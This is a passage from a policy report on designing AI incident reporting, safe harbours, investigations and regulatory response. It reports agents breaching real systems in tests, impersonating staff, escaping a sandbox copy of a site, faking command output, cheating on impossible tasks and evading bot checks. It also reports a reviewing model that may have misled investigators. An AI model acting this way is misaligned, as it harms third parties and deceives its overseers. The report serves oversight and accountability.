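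AI incidents have the same problem. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards (the safety documents that accompany its models), three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. Anthropic may account for more of the incidents because it published more, so these counts don't show that its agents misbehave more often than OpenAI's. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies concealed or failed to notice.

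The best-known failure under the NHTSA order involved Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging.

California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars about three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. Later that year it admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The suspension cost Cruise far more than the two payments.

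The model predicts a complete report in this case, because the robotaxi's cameras had recorded the dragging and Cruise could hardly expect it to stay secret. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to mislead them. If that's right, larger penalties might not have helped, because nobody was calculating the odds of exposure. Requiring Cruise to attach the complete video would have been more useful. An AI authority could similarly ask for the relevant part of an agent's log, which is harder to make misleading than a summary.

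### Seven choices and nine industries

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They break the design of a reporting system into seven choices.

| Design dimension | Options | What the nine industries show |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or holding companies accountable | Few systems do both, because the goals require different rules |
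| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, employees, companies, third parties, governments | Regulators usually receive compulsory reports; other agencies find it easier to win trust |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Most systems don't cover both safety and rights |
| Level of risk | Hazards, situations that expose people to them, near misses, harm | Many systems take near misses and harm through the same channel |
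| Enforcement | Compulsory or voluntary | Compulsory reporting generally covers severe harm |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Companies that must report usually have to identify themselves |
| Action afterwards | Sharing information, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Learning requires investigation and follow-up as well as reports |

The first choice affects most of the others. Pilots won't confess mistakes to an agency that wants to fine people, but an agency that has promised never to fine anyone can't do much about a reckless airline. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a government that wants both candid reports and enforcement may need separate systems. This is a strong argument against just adding a safe harbour to an existing law like SB 53 and expecting companies to be candid with an office that shares reports with the state attorney general.

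Voluntary systems are most useful for near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Wei and Heim report that researchers generally agree that people shouldn't suffer for reporting their own near misses. They don't rule out making those reports compulsory, so a government could require a near-miss report and still promise not to punish the reporter for its contents.

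Having several reporting channels can also bring in incidents and details that a single channel would miss. A study of aircraft collisions with wildlife estimated that 91% were reported to the FAA. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7%. With AI, the developer may have the agent's log while a customer has the damaged server, so neither can give a full account alone.

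Compulsory reporting can change how companies behave as well as what they disclose. Kesari's 2023 study, which Wei and Heim cite, found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%. Companies may have improved their security to avoid having to report breaches.

But companies also look for exceptions. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then didn't report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches. Car manufacturers similarly exploited vague wording when NHTSA asked them for documents about safety defects. One insisted that a problem wasn't related to safety and later recalled cars because of it. SB 53's exception for deception in tests designed to provoke it is reasonable,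 but a developer could turn it into a similar loophole by stretching it to cover whatever went wrong in a test.

### What each protection costs other people

Protecting a reporter usually means taking something away from someone else, often the person the incident hurt.

| Protection | What the reporter gains | Usual exceptions | What the public or injured people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The authority knows who reported but keeps it from the public | Urgent warnings, court orders, sharing between agencies | Customers can't tell which product failed, and outsiders can't check the authority's work |
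| Limits on use | Officials or plaintiffs can't use the report against the reporter | Crimes, deliberate acts, accidents, facts available elsewhere | Possibly the clearest evidence of fault |
| Anonymity | Even the authority doesn't know who reported | Some systems don't allow it for compulsory reports | The chance to question the reporter or find out who was responsible |
| Whistleblower rights | The employer can't legally punish the employee | Knowingly false claims; disclosures to the wrong recipient | Usually little, though a careless disclosure may reveal private data or a working attack |

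*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a voluntary national reporting hub for AI that would combine several of these protections. Contributors could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, and only government agencies could see sensitive details of AI systems. The form would require very little information, though contributors could provide much more. Contributors would get earlier or fuller access to the hub's data unless they refused to let the hub share even a redacted version of their report. The estimated cost is $10 million to $25 million a year.

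Croxton and colleagues wanted NIST to run the hub, for much the same reason that NASA runs ASRS. NIST works closely with companies but doesn't regulate them. However, the hub's staff could pass reports to the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which both bring cases against companies. Croxton and colleagues say the government should take steps to minimise retribution, but they don't specify any. A developer's lawyer would probably advise writing every report as though a prosecutor would read it. The aviation rule is more reassuring because it spells out for pilots exactly what the FAA can't do.

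Confidentiality is easiest to justify when the people at risk are warned some other way. If the authority keeps Birch's report on the Dublin hospital alarm from the newspapers, the other hospitals are no worse off as long as Birch has phoned them, but the dead patient's family may never learn that software was involved. A confidentiality rule should therefore not override any duty to inform people harmed by an incident.

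A limit on the use of reports in lawsuits has a different drawback for the family. A 2005 US law protects the analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations, but not the patients' original medical records. A similar rule for Birch would let the family's lawyers obtain the agent's log but not Birch's frank explanation of its mistakes. That is a fair trade only if the log still exists. GovAI recommends that governments specify which data developers must preserve, and any limit on the use of reports ought to depend on such a requirement.

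Anonymous reporting works better for individuals than for companies. There are so few frontier developers that a detailed report may reveal which one sent it, and a report vague enough to avoid this may be useless. An employee of a large company is more likely to stay anonymous. However, Wei and Heim note that people still fear discovery in anonymous systems, and that investigators may be unable to follow up on reports. A system can make follow-up easier by giving reporters a code they can use to read and answer questions.

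### Employees who report their own company

Whistleblower protection matters most when a company has decided not to report. In the model, it increases p because every employee who knows about the incident might disclose it. If ten employees know and each has an independent 3% chance of telling an authority, the chance that at least one will is about 26%. That is just over the 25% threshold in the first example, so a self-interested developer would choose to report the incident.

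SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the employee every month on the investigation.

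The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Alder's tester would probably qualify, but an office administrator who read an alarming email probably wouldn't. The danger must also be catastrophic, unless the employee is reporting a breach of the law. A trick that could stop one town's water pumps might not meet that test. California's other whistleblower laws also protect employees who report suspected breaches of the law, but in 2026 companies could legally keep quiet about many worrying events in AI.

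The EU applies its general whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers current and former employees, job applicants and contractors, which suits an industry that relies heavily on outside testers. But it too focuses on breaches of law, so an employee who discloses a near miss that nobody has to report may still be taking a risk.

Croxton and colleagues also recommended protecting employees, and pointed to reports that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from speaking. They suggested modelling the protection on SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, which would have barred employers from stopping or punishing employees who disclosed an AI incident to a suitable government agent. A rule that protects disclosure of any incident or near miss to the authority would be simpler for employees to rely on, because they wouldn't first have to decide whether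 the danger was catastrophic.

### Designing a safe harbour

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reporting, alongside compulsory reporting of near misses and independent investigation of serious incidents. This combination makes more sense than a safe harbour alone, since the drug evidence suggests that people often stay silent if they face no consequences for it. A pilot is also sensible because it is hard to predict how safe harbours would affect developers' precautions.

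The developer should have to report promptly, warn the people affected, keep its records and answer follow-up questions. In return, the authority could promise not to impose a penalty based on the report. The protection shouldn't cover deliberate harm or prevent injured people from seeking compensation. Allowing compensation claims keeps R higher than developers would like, but barring them would leave injured people to bear their own losses so that the authority could get information.

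Safe harbours are hardest to design for honest mistakes. Anthropic's July disclosure missed one of its four break-ins. Anthropic says it relied on an AI agent's search partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Cruise also submitted an incomplete account, but its staff knew about the dragging. A safe harbour that required every report to be complete would have penalised Anthropic for disclosing quickly, while one that excused every omission would have let Cruise claim protection too. Protection should instead depend on what the people preparing the report knew and whether the company corrected it promptly once it learned more.

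### When the other party may publish

In October 2026, a case of voluntary reporting partly tested the incentive to conceal incidents. Trajectory Labs, which tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. According to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), the agents searched the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for answers that didn't exist. They looked for hidden parts of the site, tried to get their own commands to run on its database, and impersonated Epoch employees by name and job title. Trajectory then redirected them to a local copy of the site. The agents worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's IP address and returned to the real site twice.

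Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in October and says that the agents accessed no private data. Epoch AI and Trajectory published their accounts on the same day in November. Trajectory described its own failures in detail, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch AI proposed that evaluators obtain informed consent before a test, monitor it actively and report fully afterwards.

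Neely argues that, with no regulator requiring either report, both organisations stayed honest because each was certain the other would publish. California and New York place their reporting duties on developers, so a testing company can easily fall outside them. In the model, if Trajectory thought there was a 90% chance that Epoch would publish, its average loss would be 36 if it concealed and only 10 if it disclosed.

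This is plausible for Trajectory but less so for Epoch, which had much less to hide because it was the target. They also published on the same day, which suggests that they coordinated, and if so, neither had to guess what the other would do. Neely concedes that both had reputational reasons to be open. The case is good evidence that voluntary reports can be frank, but weak evidence about what made these two reports frank.

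It also depended on Epoch being independent and technically skilled. In another 2026 case, the public had to wait to learn about a problem that several companies already knew about. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular told OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google in late July that their models had breached real systems during its tests. The companies disclosed this separately over seven weeks. Google did so last, in September, about four months after its model's break-ins. Irregular confirmed only then that all four companies' breaches were part of the same issue.

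Once the first company disclosed its breaches, the others must have known that theirs might come out too. But Irregular had a commercial reason not to expose its customers, and none of the four companies had an obvious reason to speak for the others. Constantin argues that the link changes how people should interpret the incidents, because one badly configured test environment is a supplier management problem, while four unrelated escapes would suggest something more general about the models. A joint notice in late July would have made the link clear immediately. Requiring testing companies to report would have done the same without requiring competitors to cooperate.

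Voluntary publication is a poor way for a victim to learn of an incident, even when the report is candid. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did better when agents it was testing misused GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It told GitHub before publishing its account, then worked with the site to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted.

Outsiders can also expose incidents that nobody has admitted to. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* publishes evidence of AI agents' activity on the public internet. One October post named several models, including Grok 4.5 and versions of MiniMax and GLM, whose agents had tried to get around a US government website's registration and bot checks, though it isn't established whether any succeeded. Another described agents that were apparently searching historical newspapers, but Transluce couldn't identify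 the model or its operator. Exposure puts no pressure on a developer that expects to stay unidentified. GovAI's proposal to make agents easier to attribute reliably would help, because a website owner could then find out whose agent had visited. It would help less with a victim like the Philadelphia police, who didn't know there was anything to trace.

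## What the authority does with a report

On Monday 8 March, three authorities receive Birch's notice about the bedside alarm in Dublin. An official at each should acknowledge it within the hour and tell Birch who is handling the case. Birch then has somebody to phone when it finds a mistake, and a record that it met its deadline.

The official next has to decide how urgent the report is. On the first day, that depends more on whether the harm could continue, who could stop it and whether they already know than on the death, which is the worst fact in the notice but can't be reversed. Alarms may still be off at other hospitals, so the official should ask Birch which other customers have given the agent similar access, then have health authorities warn any hospital that Birch hasn't reached.

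The official should also tell Birch that day to keep the agent's log and instructions, any alerts, and a copy of the exact version of the model. Otherwise Birch might replace the model within weeks, and nobody would be able to test it.

Analysts can then look for similar reports from other companies, which a single developer usually can't do. If a bank has reported that another developer's agent got around a restriction in the same way but did no damage, an analyst who files reports only by harm will separate that incident from one that caused a death, even if they had the same cause. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish classification schemes that record why an incident occurred from schemes that record what harm it did, and argue that a database can benefit from using several at once. One scheme also marks each label as "known" or "potential", which suits a report written in three days. A field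 for outside suppliers would help too. With that field, an authority that had reports from all four customers of the testing company Irregular could have connected their break-ins in one search.

The authority waits until after this to investigate causes, get the developer to make changes and publish what it has learned. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, advised the UK government to follow a similar order, with a coordinated response where speed is critical and root-cause investigations afterwards.

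### How many analysts this takes

Suppose six developers each send 40 near-miss reports a month and an analyst needs ten hours to study each one (these numbers are invented). Studying every report would take 2,400 hours a month, or 16 analysts working 150 hours each. The table compares this with two designs that need less analyst time.

| Design | Reports a month | Analyst hours | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
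| Study every near miss for 10 hours | 240 | 2,400 | 16 |
| Narrow threshold: one serious report per developer, studied for 40 hours | 6 | 240 | 1.6 |
| Sort every near miss in 30 minutes, then study 24 of them for 10 hours | 240 | 360 | 2.4 |

An authority that sorts every report but studies only a tenth of them needs less than one additional analyst compared with the narrow threshold, even though it receives 40 times as many reports. Whether near-miss reports would overwhelm an authority therefore depends largely on whether it tries to study them all.

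Sampling can miss repeated tricks, though. Suppose five of the 240 reports describe the same new trick. A random sample of 24 has a 41% chance of including at least one of them, but only an 8% chance of including the two or more an analyst would need to notice the repetition. Whoever does the half-hour sort therefore has to record a few searchable facts about every report, such as the barrier the agent passed and the tool it used. Analysts should choose most of the 24 because they look worrying, and pick the rest at random to check whether the sorting is missing anything.

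None of these figures includes keeping an official on duty at all hours. That takes about 730 hours a month, or roughly five people, which is more than either of the less labor-intensive designs needs for analysis. An emergency agency that already staffs a duty desk could share that desk, as long as the person answering knows which AI specialist to call.

The authority may find it harder to recruit people who can read an agent's log than to pay their salaries, because developers want to hire them too. Kolt and colleagues suggested that legislation could give government the resources to build this technical capacity, and that auditors approved by the regulator could help detect misreporting.

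### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident

One serious investigation can take up much of a small authority's time. The most detailed public example so far is the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI invited after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July. They planned to spend two days at its offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total.

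Wijk and colleagues interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and worked with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

The investigators got much of this evidence only because they checked for missing transcripts. OpenAI had given them about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took a random sample of the agents' messages, tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it, and found that most of those agents weren't in the set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a broader set, which raised the share to a little over 90%. Any authority that asks a developer for relevant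 logs should run the same test before it draws conclusions.

OpenAI had a good deal of control over the questions. It set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI added the last question, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was useful because an estimated 30–40% of the target programs could not be attacked in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

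But the agreed scope left out most questions about OpenAI's own conduct. Although the inquiry explains in detail why the agents attacked, it does not explain why nobody stopped them sooner. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs. They also did not examine the message boards that agents had used in training since May, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or how training had produced the behaviour.

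The investigators also couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a reasonable safety measure, but it ruled out some obvious experiments, such as testing whether the model still cheated when given a solvable task. The day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR had published a proposal for how such investigations should work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR called for independent researchers to conduct or at least review investigations of the most serious cases, with access to run the models and analyse training data, neither of which it got here.

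Some of the evidence was unreliable because the agents had learned to fake the output of their own commands. Wijk and colleagues found such fakes in about 7% of the transcripts, all apparently small tests. The investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they delegated most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. A public authority would have as much text to review, but it could at least use a different developer's model and run it on its own machines to keep the logs private.

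OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the scope and terms of the engagement. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and cut some context about how the main model was trained. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether the cuts had removed anything important. They wrote that the cuts had removed nothing important except where noted.

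They also admitted that they knew a damaging report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. This is a strong argument for not leaving such inquiries to invitation, because even a scrupulous investigator has to consider how a report will affect future invitations.

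The inquiry was still worth having. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) complained that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew, and found METR and Redwood's far more revealing. One reader of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted a neutral party to have "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". The reader suggested that if companies wouldn't offer that, legislators should consider requiring it for incidents above a set level of severity.

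### The accident-investigator model

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and major accidents in other kinds of transport. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, writes and enforces aviation rules. The separation matters because a weak rule or a careless inspection may be one of the causes of a crash.

| | METR and Redwood's inquiry | NTSB investigation |
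|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The developer, by invitation | The board, under its legal mandate |
| Who sets the scope | The developer and the investigators, by agreement | The board |
| Access to evidence | What the developer supplies on request | The board can examine wreckage and subpoena records |
| The company's role | Supplies data and may redact the report | Supplies technical experts but doesn't write the findings |
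| Time to publication | Four weeks from agreed terms | Often one to two years, with a preliminary report after about a month |
| Follow-up | None | Public recommendations, which the board tracks |

The NTSB relies heavily on the companies it investigates, because an aircraft's manufacturer usually knows the most about it. Manufacturers and airlines become "parties" to the investigation, which means they provide engineers to help establish the facts but take no part in the final analysis. An AI investigator could treat Birch's engineers the same way. Federal law also keeps NTSB reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it a little easier for companies to cooperate.

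Parts of the NTSB's approach transfer poorly to AI. An airliner design stays in service for decades, so a lesson that arrives after two years is still useful. By then, few people may be using the AI model involved in an incident. METR and Redwood's four weeks is a better target for a first report. The NTSB also has more than a thousand aviation accidents a year to keep its staff in practice. An AI board might have only a few major incidents, although its investigators could study near misses between them.

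GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It observes that the voluntary inquiries of 2026 produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because of their limited scope, and that EU rules don't require any outside investigation. A sensible arrangement would be for a small public body to set the questions, compel access, and hire specialists from organisations like METR for each case. The public body should pay the specialists so that neither their fees nor their next job depends on the developer.

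### Making sure that repairs happen

Even a good investigation changes nothing if the developer doesn't act on its findings, so GovAI wants developers to make plans to fix the failures. It wants authorities to check that developers carry out those plans and that the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

In Birch's case, the authority could ask for a plan within 30 days, with a named executive and a date for each repair. It should then test the repairs rather than accept a letter saying they are done. Testers could put the repaired agent in a copy of the hospital's network, give it the task it had in March and see whether it can still reach the alarm server. The authority would keep the case open until the agent could no longer reach it.

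The NTSB can't order anyone to act on its recommendations. It publishes them and labels which ones remain open and which responses it considers unacceptable. That puts some pressure on a regulator or company that would rather ignore them, but a reckless developer might accept the embarrassment. Another authority therefore needs the power to order a fix, and the investigator should be able to say publicly when that authority hasn't used it.

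### What California and the EU do so far

In California, Cal OES receives the reports and the attorney general can seek penalties in court, but the state hasn't created an investigator. SB 53 doesn't give Cal OES the power to order a repair or require an independent inquiry. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an anonymised, aggregated annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would compromise security or public safety.

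The EU's AI Office has much more power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can also fine developers for breaching the Act.

The AI Office was quick to use these powers, sending its first formal requests to general-purpose model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers'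 models, all of which could alert it to incidents that a developer hasn't reported. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

Formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may come next. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission had asked both companies for more detail about the breaches and whether they affected EU-based organisations. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

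According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The case would then depend on whether the company had prepared for an escape, rather than on whether the escape was reportable. This approach is attractive because the failures began well before any agent reached Hugging Face, but the Act's exemption for research is a direct obstacle.

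Even if the Commission wins, a case of this kind is a poor substitute for an accident investigation. Its purpose is to decide whether a company broke the law, which discourages candour. The Commission would also probably spend little time examining whether its own supervision was adequate. Unlike METR, though, the Commission can insist on an answer.

### Deciding what to publish

If investigators have finished with the Dublin case and want to publish, they have three reasons to withhold some information, and each applies for a different length of time.

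The method the agent used to reach the alarm server stops being dangerous once other hospitals have fixed the same flaw, so the authority can publish it then. The patient's privacy will still need protection. Even without the name, the date and city could identify the patient to neighbours and colleagues, so the authority should consult the family and perhaps give only the month.

Commercial secrecy is harder to judge. Other developers may well need to know how Birch's training taught the agent to treat restrictions as obstacles, though they don't need its source code. Birch will probably regard its training methods as its most valuable secret. OpenAI's cuts to the METR report raised the same conflict, because some of what it cut was context about how the main model was trained and used. The authority could send such material in confidence to other developers' safety teams and publish a general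 description. Birch can propose each cut and give a reason, but the investigator should decide whether to accept it. The published version should list what kinds of information are missing and why, so that readers don't mistake a gap for a finding that nothing happened.

Delay is also risky. If the authority publishes nothing until it has settled the last trade-secret claim, a third developer may release an agent with the same fault in the meantime. It makes sense to publish a page of practical advice within weeks, even if the full report takes a year.

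### When the totals mislead

Annual summaries avoid many of these difficulties because they leave out the details, but with so few developers the totals can easily mislead. Suppose two developers report 20 near misses each in the first year, for a total of 40. In the second year all six developers report ten each, and the total rises to 60. A newspaper could accurately write that reported near misses had risen by half, even though the two developers that reported in both years had halved theirs.

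In the third year, the authority stops counting attempts that the outermost barrier blocked, which had made up half of the reports. The total drops to 30, even though the agents have not changed. To keep readers from misreading the drop, the authority could publish that year's total under both the old and new definitions, along with the number of developers that reported and the number that were required to report.

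Categories can also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the technology of a decade ago would now put most incidents under "other", but that constantly revising the categories would make it impossible to compare one year's figures with the next year's. An authority can reduce the problem by keeping the original descriptions, so analysts can reclassify old reports when the categories change.

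Anonymity is also harder to protect in a group this small. If only two developers report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. An authority could hide individual figures by combining several years or categories, but readers would then learn even less from the summary.

California's first summary may show no critical safety incidents, even though several developers' agents broke into other organisations' systems during the year it covers. None of the year's known breakouts clearly met the state's threshold, but reports to Cal OES are confidential, so outsiders don't know how many it has received. A count of zero would be accurate under the law's definition, and Cal OES should print that definition beside it.

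## Joining sharing, reporting and response in one system

When the testing company Irregular told four AI developers in July 2026 that their models had breached real systems, each developer decided whom to tell next. With a rule about where to send such messages, people could have connected the cases sooner. Sharing, reporting and response need several such rules, because information that arrives through one often matters to the others.

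### What has to pass between the tools

A warning shared among developers may lead one of them to discover an incident it must report. A report may show that someone needs immediate help, and the developer that responds usually learns something its competitors need to know. The table lists a suggested rule for each handover between sharing, reporting and response. The time limits are proposals, except the reporting deadlines, which are set by law.

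| What passes | Sender | Recipient | What the recipient may use it for | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of a flaw | The developer that finds it | Safety teams at other developers | Testing and repairing their own systems | 24 hours after confirming the flaw, if it could hurt people |
| Answer: affected, not affected or still testing | Each developer that gets the warning | The sharing forum's manager | Tracking repairs | Three working days |
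| Notice that a dangerous flaw affects several developers | The forum's manager | The authority | Warning people, but not penalising the sender | 24 hours after a second developer confirms the flaw |
| Report of an incident that the warning brought to light | The developer whose model was involved | The authority | Oversight, within the limits of any safe harbour | The legal deadline, counted from when the developer finds the incident |
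| Call for help | The authority | A security agency, hospital or anyone else who can act | Containing the harm | One hour, if the harm could continue |
| Lessons of the response | The developer, or the authority if the developer doesn't send them | Other developers | Testing and repairing their own systems | Seven days after containment for a short note, 60 days for a full account |

Limits on how information may be used should still apply when the recipient passes it on. If Birch gives other developers a working attack for testing, and one of them copies it into an incident report, the authority shouldn't publish the attack just because it was in a report.

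The Frontier Model Forum blames vague mandates for two problems: participants receive messages without context or clear relevance to their work, and other information never reaches the people who need it because nobody is assigned to receive it. Each recipient in the table should therefore be a named person with a deputy.

After an incident, developers can easily neglect its lessons because the emergency is over and their lawyers would prefer that no one discuss it. Hoefer notes that other people could use these lessons too. For example, evaluators could test for behaviour that has happened in real incidents, and insurers could learn which controls reduce risk.

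### Sharing that triggers a report by accident

The Forum warns against sharing arrangements that inadvertently trigger reporting duties, because companies would then limit what they share. This could happen if a law treated a company as having discovered an incident whenever it received information about one. It could also happen if a regulator attended the forum's meetings, because a message to the members would also be notice to the government.

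The same problem would discourage companies from receiving warnings. Suppose each shared flaw affects three other developers on average, and every affected developer has to report it, including the one that shared it. Ten warnings a month would then produce 40 reports about ten flaws. A developer could avoid most of this work by leaving the forum, but it would then lose the warnings.

The Forum's warning is persuasive for a flaw that has hurt nobody, because Birch shouldn't take on a duty to report by telling its competitors about a problem it could legally have kept to itself. The warning is much weaker for an event that is already reportable. If Birch's agent has killed someone, Birch must report the death whether or not it has told the forum. A law could cover both cases by stating that sharing information neither creates nor removes a duty to report.

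That rule wouldn't remove every legal risk. A frank message to the forum records what a company knew and when, and that record could help a plaintiff or prosecutor, as Hoefer says of incident reports. In a survey of healthcare providers cited in Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected their reports from disclosure in court. Wei and Heim also note that companies that fear litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. Barring plaintiffs from using the forum's messages is reasonable as long as they can still obtain the underlying logs.

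Europe's aviation rules suggest that governments can combine a reporting duty with protection for people who report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which examines incident reporting for AI agents, cites Regulation 376/2014. This law combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, removes identities from reports, and supports a "just culture", in which staff don't face punishment for honest mistakes. The paper suggests similar support for reports under Article 73 of the EU AI Act.

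### What the authority may never hear

A protected forum could also leave the public authority uninformed. Its members might know for months that most leading models share a dangerous flaw without telling the officials responsible for public safety, and the law might not require them to report it if nobody had been hurt.

Outsiders find it hard to tell what is shared under the Forum's agreement. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an assessment of AI companies, describes the details of how it is implemented and used as unclear. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience warned that the British government department responsible for AI also lacked a central, up-to-date picture of incidents, and that existing regulators' reports were unlikely to capture new harms from frontier AI. ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls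 for UK incident reporting system* quotes the Centre's advice that the government should find out about these harms "not through the news".

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan propose that companies publish part of their incident data or send oversight bodies periodic reports on trends. A quarterly report would help an authority plan its work, but it would arrive too late to warn of a flaw that could hurt somebody next week. The forum's manager should report such flaws using the notice described in the table. The notice needn't identify the developers, as long as the authority can reach them quickly through the manager.

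A manager paid by the members has a reason to interpret "dangerous" narrowly. The authority could check for this by reading a random sample of the forum's messages each year, under a rule that it can't use them to impose penalties. Some members might then move their most candid conversations to private phone calls, so a government should try the inspections for a year and see whether the number and quality of warnings fall.

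### Reports that nobody can act on

The Forum also warns that requiring companies to report doesn't create the capacity to respond. The July 2026 attack supports this. Hugging Face had told law enforcement about its intruder by 16 July, but as far as the public record shows, it and OpenAI identified the source of the attack without outside help.

Capacity is also a concern in the US government. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes the government division that assesses new AI products as tiny. In November it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House. Such an office might struggle to analyse a report of a serious incident outside working hours, whatever the law required developers to send.

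Reporting duties shouldn't wait until the authority is ready, since even one official with a telephone can warn a hospital. The Forum recommends building response capacity in parallel with reporting obligations, in proportion to the expected number and severity of incidents. But an authority can't estimate either well until reports start to arrive, so its first estimate has to be a guess. It could start with a short list of reportable events and one staffed duty desk, then review both after six months.

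Legislators can easily test the desk that receives incident reports by having someone send it a practice report on a weekend and timing how long it takes for someone who can act on it to call back. If nobody calls until Monday, new reporting requirements won't fix the delay.

### Four ways to organise the work

A government could make one agency responsible for information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. It could keep an industry forum, a regulator and a security agency separate, or put a neutral body between the companies and the regulator. It could also create a joint operations team, in which companies and agencies work together during an incident while each keeps its own legal duties. The staffing figures assume that each desk taking urgent calls at all hours needs five people.

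| | One agency | Separate forum, regulator and security agency | Neutral body | Joint team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | Low, because the agency can punish what it hears | High in the forum, low with the regulator | High, if companies trust the body | Fairly high, if the law limits what the regulator can use |
| Speed | Fast once somebody tells the agency | Slow between organisations | About a day slower, while staff remove names | Fastest |
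| Accountability | Clear for companies, weak for the agency itself | Clear within each organisation, weak between them | Weak for protected reports | Clear only if each duty has a named owner |
| Cost in duty staff | 5 | 15 | 10, including the regulator's desk | 5, on loan from the members |
| Main conflict of interest | The agency would investigate its own response | The companies pay for the forum | The body needs the companies' goodwill | Staff see competitors' unrepaired flaws |

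The EU's AI Office is fairly close to the single-agency model, since it receives reports, can evaluate models and can impose fines. The White House task force has some of the same problem. Emil Michael, the defence official designing its reporting process, has threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The threat may get companies to respond when he contacts them, but it probably won't encourage an engineer to volunteer an embarrassing near miss, even if agencies follow the task force's advice to limit liability for companies that report.

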